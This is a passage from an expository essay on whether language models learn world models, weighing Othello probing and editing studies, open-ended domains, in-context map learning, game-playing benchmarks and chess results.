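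The danger is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction best changes the output. A probe for x fitted to h₂ and h₃ would give h₃ no weight, since it never varies, but a search for effective edits would probably include it. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, take the second approach. They don't use probes, which may not match how a model makes its predictions, and instead adjust the activation directly to make one continuation more likely than another. They report more reliable control than earlier methods. But because the method chooses edits for their effect on the output, its success can't show that the model normally uses a particular representation to produce that output.

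This objection is weaker against the Othello edits, because researchers fitted those probes only to read the board. For the objection to hold, a silent pathway would have to produce the right set of legal moves on many different boards.

### The same board under different rules

The Othello result still depends on the rules of the game. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained identical transformers on ordinary Othello and three simpler variants. In one variant, a player may move next to any of their own discs. In another, discs never flip. The third combines both changes.

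Probes could read the board well in every case, but edits along the probes' directions became less effective with each simplification. This makes sense when discs never flip but the other rules stay the same, because every game then fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern. A disc's colour depends only on its square, so the network doesn't have to track it. Edits also worked much less well in the variant with the new placement rule and ordinary flipping, which is more surprising because the legal moves there still depend on every disc's colour. Flips are rarer in this game, at 0.27 per move compared with 2.2 in ordinary Othello.

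Brodjian and colleagues found a different problem in Rayworld, a simulation of two discs that move at constant speed across a flat surface. At each step, the network receives only a row of pixels, as if viewing the scene from the edge, and predicts the next row. Probes could read the discs' positions from the network, but editing its activations along the probes' directions didn't move the discs in the row it predicted.

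The researchers then trained a second function to do the reverse of a probe, producing an activation from given positions and velocities. They replaced the network's own activation with the result, and this time the network predicted the right pixels. However, the function was not good at reproducing the network's real activations. Brodjian and colleagues think the network never forms a single abstract record of where the discs are. It seems to shift its recent rows of pixels and refine them into the next row. They think the function works because it supplies a partly finished row.

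The reverse function could control the network through the discs' positions even though the probe edits failed, but its success did not mean that the network represents those positions. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that representation depends on whether prediction pressures a network to compress its history into the state that interests the researcher. Prediction apparently does this in ordinary Othello, but in Rayworld a network can predict the next row of pixels without working out where the discs are.

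## How do open-ended domains differ from rule-governed ones?

The researchers knew the exact position of each disc in Rayworld, even though the network apparently didn't represent those positions. In everyday situations, it is often unclear which facts belong in the state.

Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, gives an example from the PhD thesis of Eugene Charniak, an early AI researcher. Janet and Penny go to a shop to get presents for Jack. Janet says she will buy him a top. Penny tells her not to, because he already has one, and begins another sentence with "He will". In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 completed Penny's sentence with "get a top", and then had Janet say she would get Jack a top. The continuation stays on the subject and the right person speaks next, but the conversation makes no sense. Later models don't make this mistake.

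### Othello and a story about a present

| | Othello | The story about Jack |
|---|---|---|
| Can one list the possible states? | Yes: the contents of 64 squares and whose turn it is | No: there is no agreed list of relevant facts |
| Does the text fix the state? | Yes | Only in part |
| Are the rules complete and stable? | Yes | No: they have exceptions and vary with time and place |
| How densely does training cover the domain? | Very densely | Densely for common situations, thinly for unusual combinations |
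| Do errors about the state affect the next token? | Often | Only occasionally |
| Is there a true state to probe for? | Yes: a program can compute it | Only for facts that someone has chosen and labelled |

The main difference is that nobody knows all the questions needed to describe the state of the story, whereas Othello has a fixed list. This matters more than the number of states. Othello's squares have up to 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, possible arrangements, far too many to write out, but anyone can describe an arrangement by answering the same 64 questions, one for each square. Andreas draws the story's state as a graph that links people and objects, with entries such as "Jack has a top". The graph could also include the price of the top, whether the shop gives refunds, and whether Janet trusts Penny, since any of these could matter in the next sentence.

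Much of the state also remains unknown. The top in the shop may be purple, and Jack may be in the shop too. Andreas calls what a reader knows so far an "information state". A sentence such as "She gave it to him" updates it with facts the text doesn't spell out, such as that Jack now has the top and Janet doesn't. Rule-governed domains can involve uncertainty too, but with the two coins described earlier, an observer could calculate exactly how likely each coin was because the process was fully specified. The story doesn't specify a process that would let a reader calculate how likely Jack is to be in the shop.

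The rules in open-ended domains are also less reliable. In Othello, a trapped disc always turns over. Penny's objection relies on a rule like "people don't want a second one of a thing they already have". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1998) pointed out in a lecture that such a rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. Even these exceptions don't always hold, because someone can have too many marbles.

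Training covers the parts of Othello games densely, even though almost every complete game is new. Each legal move matches at least one of the 960 line patterns described earlier, so the 1.2 billion moves in the training games provide more than a million examples per pattern on average. Text from the internet also contains many stories about presents, but it may contain none about a present for a boy who collects tops, from a shop that is about to close. Nobody has a list of patterns for such stories that would show how much is missing.

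A model can also lose track of Jack's top and still predict nearly every word well. Suppose that only one word in 1,000 depends on this fact, and that forgetting it cuts that word's probability to about a seventh of what it would have been, which raises the loss on that word by 2. The average loss rises by only 0.002. Training can still respond to such a small signal if similar facts matter often enough in trillions of words. In Othello, a mistake about the board is much more likely to affect the next prediction.

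### Small worlds described in English

Andreas explains that to probe a language model for the situation a text describes, researchers need documents with known states. They can generate the text from the states or have people label it. He and his students probed pretrained models from around 2019 on two small worlds. One consisted of instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and the other of text adventure games in which a player opens doors and picks up objects.

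Linear probes recovered an object's complete state about 75% of the time for the beakers and 95% to 97% of the time for the games. The beaker result is only about 12 points better than assuming that nothing ever changes, which gives 63%. The probes' advantage over simple guesses made without a language model came from the model's training, because it disappeared when the model had random weights.

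They then tested whether the model uses this information. They took two documents, one ending with the first beaker empty and the other with the second beaker empty, and combined the first beaker's activations from the first document with the second beaker's activations from the second. If the model relied on these activations, it should now treat both beakers as empty. The instructions it generated fitted two empty beakers much more often than they fitted either document's original ending.

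Later researchers found that tracking little more than whether each beaker had been emptied could achieve most of the probe's accuracy. They built a harder version of the task, which some newer models could do, but training on code seemed to be important.

These experiments extend the evidence to models trained on ordinary language, but the worlds are still closed. Although the instructions are in English, the researchers can list every beaker, colour and permitted operation. A model could therefore track situations like these without being able to track those in an open-ended domain.

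### Poker, programs and the law

Othello and the story differ on all six points, but some domains differ from Othello on only a few. Poker, for example, has complete rules and a known set of possible deals, but the text available to one player doesn't determine the other players' cards. A simulator can still supply the true state, as it did in the poker study. Real games are more open-ended because a player's bets can depend on nerves, habits or an old quarrel.

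A programming language also has exact rules. Given a program and its input, a computer can produce the correct state after every step. The program's purpose may be much less clear. If a manager asks for a list of customers "in order of importance", a model could represent every step of the sorting correctly and still misrepresent what the manager means by importance.

Law has written rules, but they don't settle every case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles. Once a court decides, its answer can become part of the rule for later cases. The facts may also remain in dispute, so a judgment gives a researcher the court's version of events, which may not be the true one.

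Evidence from a closed domain can therefore apply to some parts of an open one. If a network handles hidden cards well, that is some evidence about how it would handle facts a story leaves out, but little evidence about how it would handle a vague rule.

### The blocks world and the everyday world

AI researchers had a similar argument long before language models. In the late 1960s, Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks around a table and discussed them in English. It could answer questions such as "Can a pyramid support a block?", according to Quanta Magazine. SHRDLU had a world model in a fairly strong sense, because it stored the position of every block and could plan a series of moves. Researchers called such settings micro-worlds, and many hoped to extend and combine them until they covered the everyday world.

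Dreyfus (1981), in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation*, argued that micro-worlds couldn't be extended to the everyday world because they aren't small pieces of it. For example, a user could tell SHRDLU that she owned certain blocks, and it would then check the blocks' labels to answer questions about which were hers. For people, owning something is connected to buying, lending, stealing and giving, which involve further parts of ordinary life. Penny's remark that Jack has a top makes sense only against this background, and adding more blocks to SHRDLU's table would not supply it. In his later lecture, Dreyfus added that researchers had turned to micro-worlds because problems there didn't require common sense. If so, success in micro-worlds could hardly show how to give a program common sense.

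Another difficulty is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A logical description of an action has to specify both what the action changes and what it leaves alone. With 20 actions and 100 facts, a list of everything that stays the same could have nearly 2,000 entries. In Othello, one sentence is enough: every disc the move doesn't trap keeps its colour. Logicians later found similarly compact descriptions for other domains with a fixed list of facts and actions.

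Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor used the same name for the broader problem of working out what is relevant to a new event without checking everything one knows. If Janet buys the top, Jack's address doesn't change, but she may no longer have enough money for the bus home.

Language models don't store a list of logical statements, so they avoid the original version of the problem. They still have to work out what else changes when one fact does. Andreas and his students edited a fairly small model's representation of Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, so that the model described him as working for Apple. According to Andreas, the model would still name Pichai if asked who runs Google. This is unsurprising, because the edit changed only the representation of Pichai. But Andreas adds that editing a model's weights, which could in principle make the change consistently, doesn't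 seem to do so either.

The statistician Leonard Savage used "small world" differently, to mean a simplified description of the large world. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he considers a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth. The cook needs only two states, "the egg is good" and "the egg is rotten". Each covers a vast number of more detailed states whose differences don't matter to the decision. The difficulty is knowing whether such a description leaves out something important. Savage also thought that nobody could plan a picnic by considering every possibility, or even a game of chess, despite its exact rules.

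If everyday situations resemble Savage's small worlds, a network might handle them by learning many simplified models, similar to a model of Othello. Dreyfus's view suggests instead that a model of an isolated game lacks the background that gives everyday facts their significance.

The history of AI gives reason to distrust confident predictions in either direction. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) describes how critics said that early neural networks and symbol-manipulating programs could each solve certain easy problems, but that there was no reason to expect either approach to work in the real world. James Lighthill, who reviewed AI research in the early 1970s, blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in possible combinations as a system's knowledge increases.

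The critics were largely right about the symbolic programs. But Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had also written in 1969 that neural networks worked well on very simple problems and deteriorated on harder ones, and they suspected that adding layers wouldn't help much. Today's language models are neural networks with many layers, and the weaknesses of small networks were a poor guide to what larger ones could do.

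### The argument today

Winograd wrote SHRDLU's world model himself, whereas Othello-GPT learned to represent a board. Objections to hand-written facts therefore don't apply directly to language models. The modern argument is about the conditions under which networks learn:

1. Networks trained to predict tokens have learned to represent and use the state of some closed domains. (Empirical.)
2. They succeeded because the text fixes the state, the rules are complete, the training data are dense, and errors about the state often lead to bad predictions. (Empirical.)
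3. Open-ended domains mostly lack these features. (Partly empirical and partly true by definition.)
4. A result is good evidence about a new domain only if the conditions behind it also hold there, or if there is separate evidence that they aren't needed. (A principle of reasoning, not an empirical claim.)
5. There is little separate evidence of this kind. (Empirical.)
6. Success in closed domains is therefore weak evidence that language models have world models of open-ended ones. (The conclusion.)

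The argument doesn't show that language models lack such world models, only that the Othello results tell us little about whether they have them.

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, provide much of the case for premises 2 and 3. They think the Othello results make it realistic that next-token prediction could recover the process behind a text, but they give three reasons for caution. First, the experiments needed more than a million examples for a small domain, and nobody knows whether internet text is dense enough for larger ones. Second, each building block of the game could have its own token, which is unlikely to be true of the objects, forces and intentions in ordinary text. Third, a detailed world model may take a lot of computation to run. A physics simulation can require as much computation as a language model, so a network may use something less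 demanding instead.

Yildirim and Paul also consider colour, which should be an easy case because three numbers specify a colour and people often write about colours. In one study, distances between colours in language models correlated at only about 0.2 with the distances people perceive. Yildirim and Paul expected larger models to do better, but thought the weak result was revealing because the domain is so simple.

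Mitchell's assessment in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* supports premise 5. She finds some evidence of world models in narrow domains, but no strong evidence that large language models have abstract world models in general. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she illustrates what she means by a world model with a photograph of a street that includes a woman on a phone, a man and a dog. A person looking at it can say what might happen if an approaching driver honked, or how the picture would differ if the dog belonged to the man. Mitchell compares a language model's ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and says there isn't much evidence of detailed causal simulation.

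The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* goes further and argues that many problems in the physical world can't be turned into symbol manipulation. If so, no amount of text would be enough for those problems. The numbered argument doesn't depend on this claim.

The argument's weakest step is premise 2. The experiments show that networks succeed in domains with these features, but not that they need all of them. Chess networks learned from human games, whose moves are far from random, and other transformers represented hidden states that their input didn't determine. There is better evidence that the amount of data and the state's usefulness for prediction matter. Othello networks trained on too few games made many more illegal moves, and one network stopped tracking a second game's board when that board almost never affected the correct prediction.

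An experimenter could test the other features one at a time, for example by deleting a tenth of the moves from Othello transcripts, so that the text no longer determines the board position, or by changing the flipping rule partway through the training data. The argument would be weaker if a network still represented the board about as well as the remaining text allowed.

### Does varied text favour compact models?

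Andreas gives a reason to expect world models that doesn't depend on Othello. Someone who writes a story has a situation in mind, and the situation affects what comes next. If s stands for a possible situation, the best prediction is

P(next sentence | text) = Σ P(s | text) × P(next sentence | s)

where the sum runs over all situations that fit the text. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Jack probably doesn't want a second top (90%) but might like one (10%). If he doesn't, there is a 30% chance that Penny says he will take it back to the shop. If he would like one, the chance is 1%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 27%.

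Suppose the story also mentions that Jack collects tops, which reduces the chance that he doesn't want another to 5%. The same calculation then gives about 2.5% instead of 27%. A network could have reached the original 27% without representing what Jack wants, by learning that talk of returning things often follows "he already has one". But it would then need another association for collectors, and more for every other reason to want two. A model of what people want could handle many such cases at once. Andreas thinks this sort of inference is a good way to generate text and "maybe the only way" to do it really reliably.

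The formula describes what an ideal predictor would output, not how a real network works. An imperfect network could still do well on most text by combining a great many associations. Yildirim and Paul make a similar point about compression. A language model has too few weights to memorise all its training text, but a model of the world would be only one of many ways to compress it.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that varied training makes these alternatives less likely. They predict that different networks will converge on similar representations, which reflect the reality behind their data. They give three reasons:

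- Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few.
- Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
- Networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger networks may have a stronger tendency to do so.

If Huh and colleagues are right, open-ended text could be a better source of world models than Othello, because a network with only one task can rely on shortcuts that would fail on other tasks. They say their argument applies only to systems that must do many tasks well.

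Mitchell takes almost the opposite view of size. She suspects that people form abstract models because they have limited memory, speed and energy, and that large networks can manage with enormous numbers of special rules instead. The Othello experiments don't settle this. Othello-GPT used many local rules even though the game is simple, but it also had only one task.

To test their prediction, Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the pictures that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the captions that a language model represented as most similar to that picture's caption, and measured the overlap. Language models that predicted text better generally agreed more with the vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1. If each model's ten closest matches are compared,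 0.16 means that they share 1.6 on average. Chance would give about 0.1 among 1,000 pictures, so the overlap would be well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a strong or a weak result.

They also give a proof for an idealised case, in which the similarity a network assigns to two observations depends only on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. This is the same quantity that explained why word vectors arrange the months in a circle. If each event corresponds to exactly one picture and one description, the pictures occur together as often as their descriptions do, so networks trained on either will learn the same similarities.

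Real pictures and descriptions don't match in this way. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph, though they found that more detailed captions led to better agreement between the models. A more basic limitation is that this quantity measures which things occur together, regardless of which comes first. Umbrellas and wet streets occur together, but closing the umbrellas won't dry the street. Even complete convergence of this kind would provide something more like a map than a working model such as an orrery or a simulator.

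Critics have also questioned what the similarity shows. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, suggests that some of the reported agreement could arise because larger networks allow more chance correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations become more similar but sees no good reason to think they converge on reality. One of its objections is that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. This objection is partly about wording, because Huh and colleagues say they mean a representation *of* that distribution. Still, two networks could agree because they share the same biases in what people photograph and write about.

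### More than one set of rules

One network can learn several sets of rules, which helps answer a simple objection to the argument from closed domains, that everyday life contains many such sets. The MetaOthello networks learned two games with conflicting rules at once and used much of the same internal representation for both. Networks can also learn things that the official rules leave out, as the chess network did when it inferred the players' skill.

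But those networks had only two rule systems to choose from, both of them complete. Everyday situations often combine systems that nobody has written down together. When a father plays chess with his young daughter on her birthday, he may avoid a winning move because he wants her to enjoy the game. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, and his feelings help determine which one he makes. To predict his move, a network has to give both the right weight. The experiments with two games don't test whether a network can combine rule systems in a new situation.

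### Partial models

People don't have a complete model of the everyday world either, so it would be unfair to require one of a language model. Yildirim and Paul point out that a rough model is enough for most tasks. To predict whether spilled water will run left or right, one needs to know which way the table slopes, but not the path of every drop. They also describe research in which people planning a route through a maze represent only some of the walls.

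Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, describes a similar ability in people, who can build a model of a new situation from parts of models they already have, but he doubts that training on ever more text is the best way to give machines this ability. He proposes using language models to translate sentences into probabilistic programs, which would do the reasoning.

If partial models are enough, the lack of a complete list of states matters less. Something still has to select the right model for each situation, which brings back the broad version of the frame problem. The partial models also have to be consistent where they overlap. In another of Andreas's experiments, his students edited a language model's representation of "fork" so that forks were for chopping wood. The edit also made the model rate forks as more likely to have a handle and to be dangerous, as a consistent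 change would require. But it also made the model more likely to give forks some property of trees, apparently just because chopping and trees occur together in text.

In 2023, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it chose the ball on the box every time. When they asked the same question about a sphere and a cube, it chose the cube on the sphere eight times out of ten. Current models may answer both correctly, and two questions are a very small test. But if GPT-4 had used even a rough model of balance for both questions, changing the words should not have reversed its answer.

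## Can general-purpose language models model a situation they have not met before?

Othello-GPT had trained on 20 million games before it was tested. A general-purpose model given the rules of an invented game, or directions through an unfamiliar town, has to work out the situation from its prompt, with its weights fixed. Readers of a new story also have to work out an unfamiliar situation from text, so these tasks test more directly whether success in closed domains could carry over to open-ended ones.

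### Where a model can keep the state

Suppose a prompt gives the rules of a new board game, lists five moves and asks for the final position. A model can keep track of the position in three places:

- In its activations. The model reads the moves and answers at once.
- In written reasoning. Reasoning models, which now include most leading chatbots, write a long passage before they answer. The model can write out the board after each move and read it back.
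- In a program or notes. The model can write a small simulator for a computer to run, or save the position in a file and look it up later.

Writing helps because a network that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers to work out the board from the moves. If it writes down the board after the first move, that text goes back in at the first layer, and the network can use every layer to update the board for the second move.

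So a correct answer that relies on writing doesn't show that the model could have tracked all five moves in its activations. Once the board is in the text, a probe could probably find it in the activations too, but Li and colleagues wouldn't call this a learned world model, because an equally simple function could read the board from the input. If the model writes a simulator, the computer tracks the board, and the model may never represent it.

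A model that writes the correct board after a move has to apply the rules to the previous board, and a model that writes a correct simulator has to specify how the game changes in general. Either would be evidence for the second sense of "world model", a model of how states change, even though the state itself is written out in text.

### A map that the model hardly uses

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can form a map from a prompt and then use it. They assigned common, unrelated words to the cells of a grid, as in this made-up example:

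```
  lamp  crow  salt  door
  milk  tent  rope  moon
  coin  frog  bell  sand
  leaf  boot  wind  cake
```

The model receives only a random walk across the grid, such as "tent, frog, bell, rope, salt, crow, tent, milk", in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. The words' usual meanings don't reveal the layout, so the model can learn it only from the walk.

The researchers used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights, and the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2. As the walk grew longer, the activations for neighbouring words generally became more alike. One measure of this is

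E = Σ(neighbours) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ(all pairs) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i. Suppose three words lie in a line, a–b–c, and each activation is a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances between neighbours add up to 2 and those between all pairs to 6, so E is 0.33. If b and c swap numbers, E rises to 0.83. A low value means that the activations follow the layout.

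In the first test, the models had to continue the walk. They reliably named a neighbour of the last word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply, but often failed when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to start a new reply. Their activations followed the layout equally well in both cases.

A model could continue the walk without using a map, by finding an earlier occurrence of the last word and copying whatever came after it, so this test does not cleanly measure whether a model uses a map. The failures in the second format show that the models had trouble applying what they had read, but the trouble could have been with copying rather than with using a map.

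The second test is harder to pass by copying. After the walk, the model gets pairs of words that follow a rule, such as "two steps down", and must complete the pair for a new word. In the grid above, "lamp" goes with "coin" and "tent" with "boot". For "salt" the answer is "bell", but those two words are never next to each other in the walk.

The models reached about 40% accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid, both for this rule and for a one-step version. Picking a random neighbour would get 33% on the one-step version. Some of the models scored above 75% when the prompt gave every word's coordinates, so they could learn the rule from the pairs. They had difficulty using the layout from the walk when they worked on the pairs. The activations for the same words followed the grid less closely in the pairs than in the walk, and longer walks didn't help.

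Lepori and colleagues then tried four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. Some did much better when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on the grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. Without the coordinates, they could usually tell that the walk came from a grid and identify its size, which is much easier than working out where each word is.

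Written reasoning had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did worse when the researchers cut its reasoning to 128 tokens, while Flash sometimes did much better with no reasoning. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash may have written a faulty account of the layout and then relied on it instead of using better information in its activations.

### Learning from solved examples

Perhaps the models had a map but didn't recognise that the task required it. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues tested this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) by placing up to 32 solved problems before the real one. Each had its own walk and word pairs. The layout and the two-step rule stayed the same, but the words were in different places, so a model couldn't copy a map from one problem to the next.

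The solved problems raised every tested model's accuracy on five kinds of layout. With 32 solved problems, GPT-6.1-Terra, an OpenAI model, exceeded 80%. The researchers had turned off its written reasoning and limited its replies to 16 tokens, so it had almost no room to work out the layout in words, and whatever it knew about the layout must have been in its activations.

For other models, much of the improvement came from a shortcut. On the 4-by-4 grid, the prompt gives six complete pairs and the first word of a seventh. No word belongs to two pairs, so 13 of the 16 words can't be the answer. A model that rules these out and guesses among the remaining three will be right a third of the time without a map of the grid. Lepori and colleagues also gave six pairs for the two-step rule on this grid, so their models' 40% accuracy was barely better than guessing by elimination.

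Matsutani and colleagues checked for the shortcut by shuffling the final problem's walk, which keeps the words but removes the information about which ones are neighbours. Three versions of Qwen3, with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, did almost as well with the shuffled walk, which suggests that they mostly learned to eliminate words. GPT-6.1-Terra and two other commercial models did clearly worse, so they had been using the order of the walk. The researchers attribute the overall gains "in large part" to elimination.

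The researchers also looked inside the Qwen3 models. A probe could tell which words were neighbours about equally well with or without solved problems, but the information moved to different directions in the activations. To see whether the models used it more, the researchers repeatedly removed the directions that the probe read. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how much each change reduced the log-probability of the correct answer, where a fall of 0.1 means that the answer became about a tenth less likely:

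| Model and grid | Solved problems | Layout removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 4 × 4 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3 4B, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 14B, 3 × 5 | 0 | −0.022 | 0.069 |
| Qwen3 14B, 3 × 5 | 16 | 0.083 | 0.018 |

Removing the layout did more damage, relative to the random change, after 16 solved problems in all 15 combinations of model and layout, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that the models had come to rely more on the layout.

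But the random change became less harmful in all 15 cases, while removing the layout became more harmful in only eight. For the 4-billion-weight model in the table, the whole difference comes from the random change. Solved problems may make a model more resistant to any disturbance. If so, the model could be relying more on the layout even when removing it does the same damage as before. The 14-billion-weight model gives clearer evidence of greater reliance, since removing the layout did more damage on every grid.

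In these experiments, a strong model could use a map that it had formed from its prompt, apparently without writing it down, so Lepori and colleagues' result is not a general limit. However, the prompt included 32 solved examples of the same kind of problem, and so many are rarely available in a new situation.

### Games from written rules

With a random walk, the model has to work out the layout itself. In general game playing, a research area that began with competitions between programs, the player instead receives the complete rules of a game it may not know. The rules are written in a logical language that a simple interpreter can run, so researchers can check every answer exactly.

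Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the rules of 35 games, including chess, draughts and versions of Pac-Man and Bomberman. The models had to write out the state as a list of facts. The table shows how often the whole answer was exactly right, averaged over the games:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
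|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after one step | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| All legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| State after five steps | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Five legal steps of the model's choice, and the resulting state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 95.6% accurate over one step and 73.4% accurate over five. If it made independent errors at a constant rate, its accuracy over five steps would be about 80%, so accumulated small errors would explain most of the decline. The five-step task also required it to work out the starting position from the rules. The model did worse on games whose rules depend on long chains of other rules.

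These scores are strict because a single wrong fact makes an answer fail. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro's positions after five steps overlapped with the correct ones by over 99% on average, but only 65% were perfect. Some failures had nothing to do with the game being played. In Battlebrushes, for example, the model recognised the relevant facts but repeatedly misplaced brackets.

Many of these games are public, and words such as "capture" or "checkers" could remind a model of things it had read. Świechowski and colleagues therefore replaced the names in the rules while keeping their logic the same. They used numbered placeholders such as "term1", unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "forest", or random strings of characters. The table shows exact answers after five steps:

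| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated nouns | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild and take it as evidence that the models can reason from the rules alone. This is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still answered more than half of the problems perfectly with every kind of disguise, but not for GPT-OSS, which lost at least three quarters of its correct answers. Unrelated nouns did the most harm overall, perhaps because their ordinary meanings interfere with the reasoning. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop caused by numbered placeholders grew from 9 percentage points after one step to 18 after ten.

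The strongest model could thus simulate many games without familiar names, although it was more reliable with them. All four models date from 2025 or earlier. The experiment also doesn't show which of the three places holds the state, since the Gemini models can reason in writing before they answer.

### Illegal moves in chess

Language models have read far more about chess than about most of those games, so their mistakes in chess are harder to explain by unfamiliarity. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), Marcus made these mistakes central to his case that language models lack world models. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable representation of some part of the world.

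Ordinary chess programs have a world model because they store the board and update it after every move. Marcus argues that a language model can play the opening by repeating common sequences, but few middle-game positions occur in its training text. If it had learned how moves change the board, it could continue to play legally, but it begins to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen can't jump over a knight, then moved a queen over a knight in a reader's game.

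Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist whom Marcus consulted, found similar problems with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. He could force it into an illegal move after as few as four moves, and he saw "no apparent progress" in chess among general reasoning models. After the release of GPT-5, Marcus again cited chess as an example of a lingering problem.

The argument is strongest where a model states a rule correctly and then breaks it. Such cases show that reciting the rules of chess is poor evidence that a model can track a game. Lack of information cannot explain the failure, since the rules and millions of games are online.

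Marcus goes further, saying that language models never form proper world models of anything, with the Othello result as the only solid exception he knows of. But by then Karvonen had found that a small transformer trained only on chess transcripts rarely made illegal moves, and that the state of the board could be read from its internal activations. Learning to predict text can therefore produce an internal model of a chess board, so the failures of general models must have a more specific cause. General models may have been trained on too few complete games, or their training, spread across so many other tasks, may have done little to reward tracking the board.

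A model can also track the board correctly and still make an illegal move. In one of o3's errors, it captured a knight with a pawn, although moving the pawn exposed its own king to the enemy queen. A player who knows where every piece stands can still overlook this. The general game playing results suggest that a model can be good at tracking pieces but poor at identifying legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact chess position after one step in 85% of tests, but a complete and correct list of legal moves in only 15%. Such a list can be long, and one mistake is enough to fail, but tracking the pieces was clearly not the main difficulty.

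Later results were mixed at first and then much better. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, December 2025) tested more than 50 models at chess against an opponent that made random moves. Many leading models still had trouble finishing games or winning consistently, although reasoning models did clearly better than the rest.

By September 2026, the best general models played chess at the level of a reasonable club player. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gives GPT-6 Astra, at a medium reasoning setting, a rating of 1864. Maia-1900, an engine designed to imitate human players rated about 1900, is rated 1816 on the same list. Astra's rating is based on only 14 games, so its plausible range is 1661 to 2066. A model that repeated openings and then lost track of the board would be unlikely to reach even 1661.

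Acher's remark about a lack of progress is therefore out of date, and poor chess can no longer be used as evidence that language models can't model a game. But a good rating doesn't show where the position is stored, because a reasoning model can write it down as it thinks, and some tests supply the current position at every turn. Only an experiment like Karvonen's could show whether Astra represents the board in its activations.

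### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games whose rules are not given. The player has to learn what the controls do and what counts as success by playing. People can solve all of the games. When the test was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, a figure that reflects rescoring in April.

In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every company's models. The same model scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing context. Managing context means deciding what a model keeps from the earlier part of a long task and in what form.

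The standard score is the right one for comparing models, but the difference between the two scores is more informative about world models. Astra's weights didn't change between the tests, so the extra 37 points must have come from how the system around the model handled what had already happened in each game. The higher score is still valid, since a person who solves a game by taking notes has also solved it. But it measures the model together with its memory system, so it can't show how much of each game the model represented in its activations.

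The rise since March is large enough to show that a general-purpose system, whatever method it uses, can now learn how many small games work without being given instructions. It's less clear how unfamiliar those games are. Once a test's format is public, a company can train its models on many similar games, which could teach them what such games tend to be like even if the test games remain secret.

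### From new games to open-ended situations

One reason to doubt that findings from closed domains apply to open-ended ones is that models may need dense training data on a domain to model it. Results from new games weaken this objection. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in games for which they probably had little or no specific training, so a model that has learned from a great deal of other material can't need dense coverage of the particular domain.

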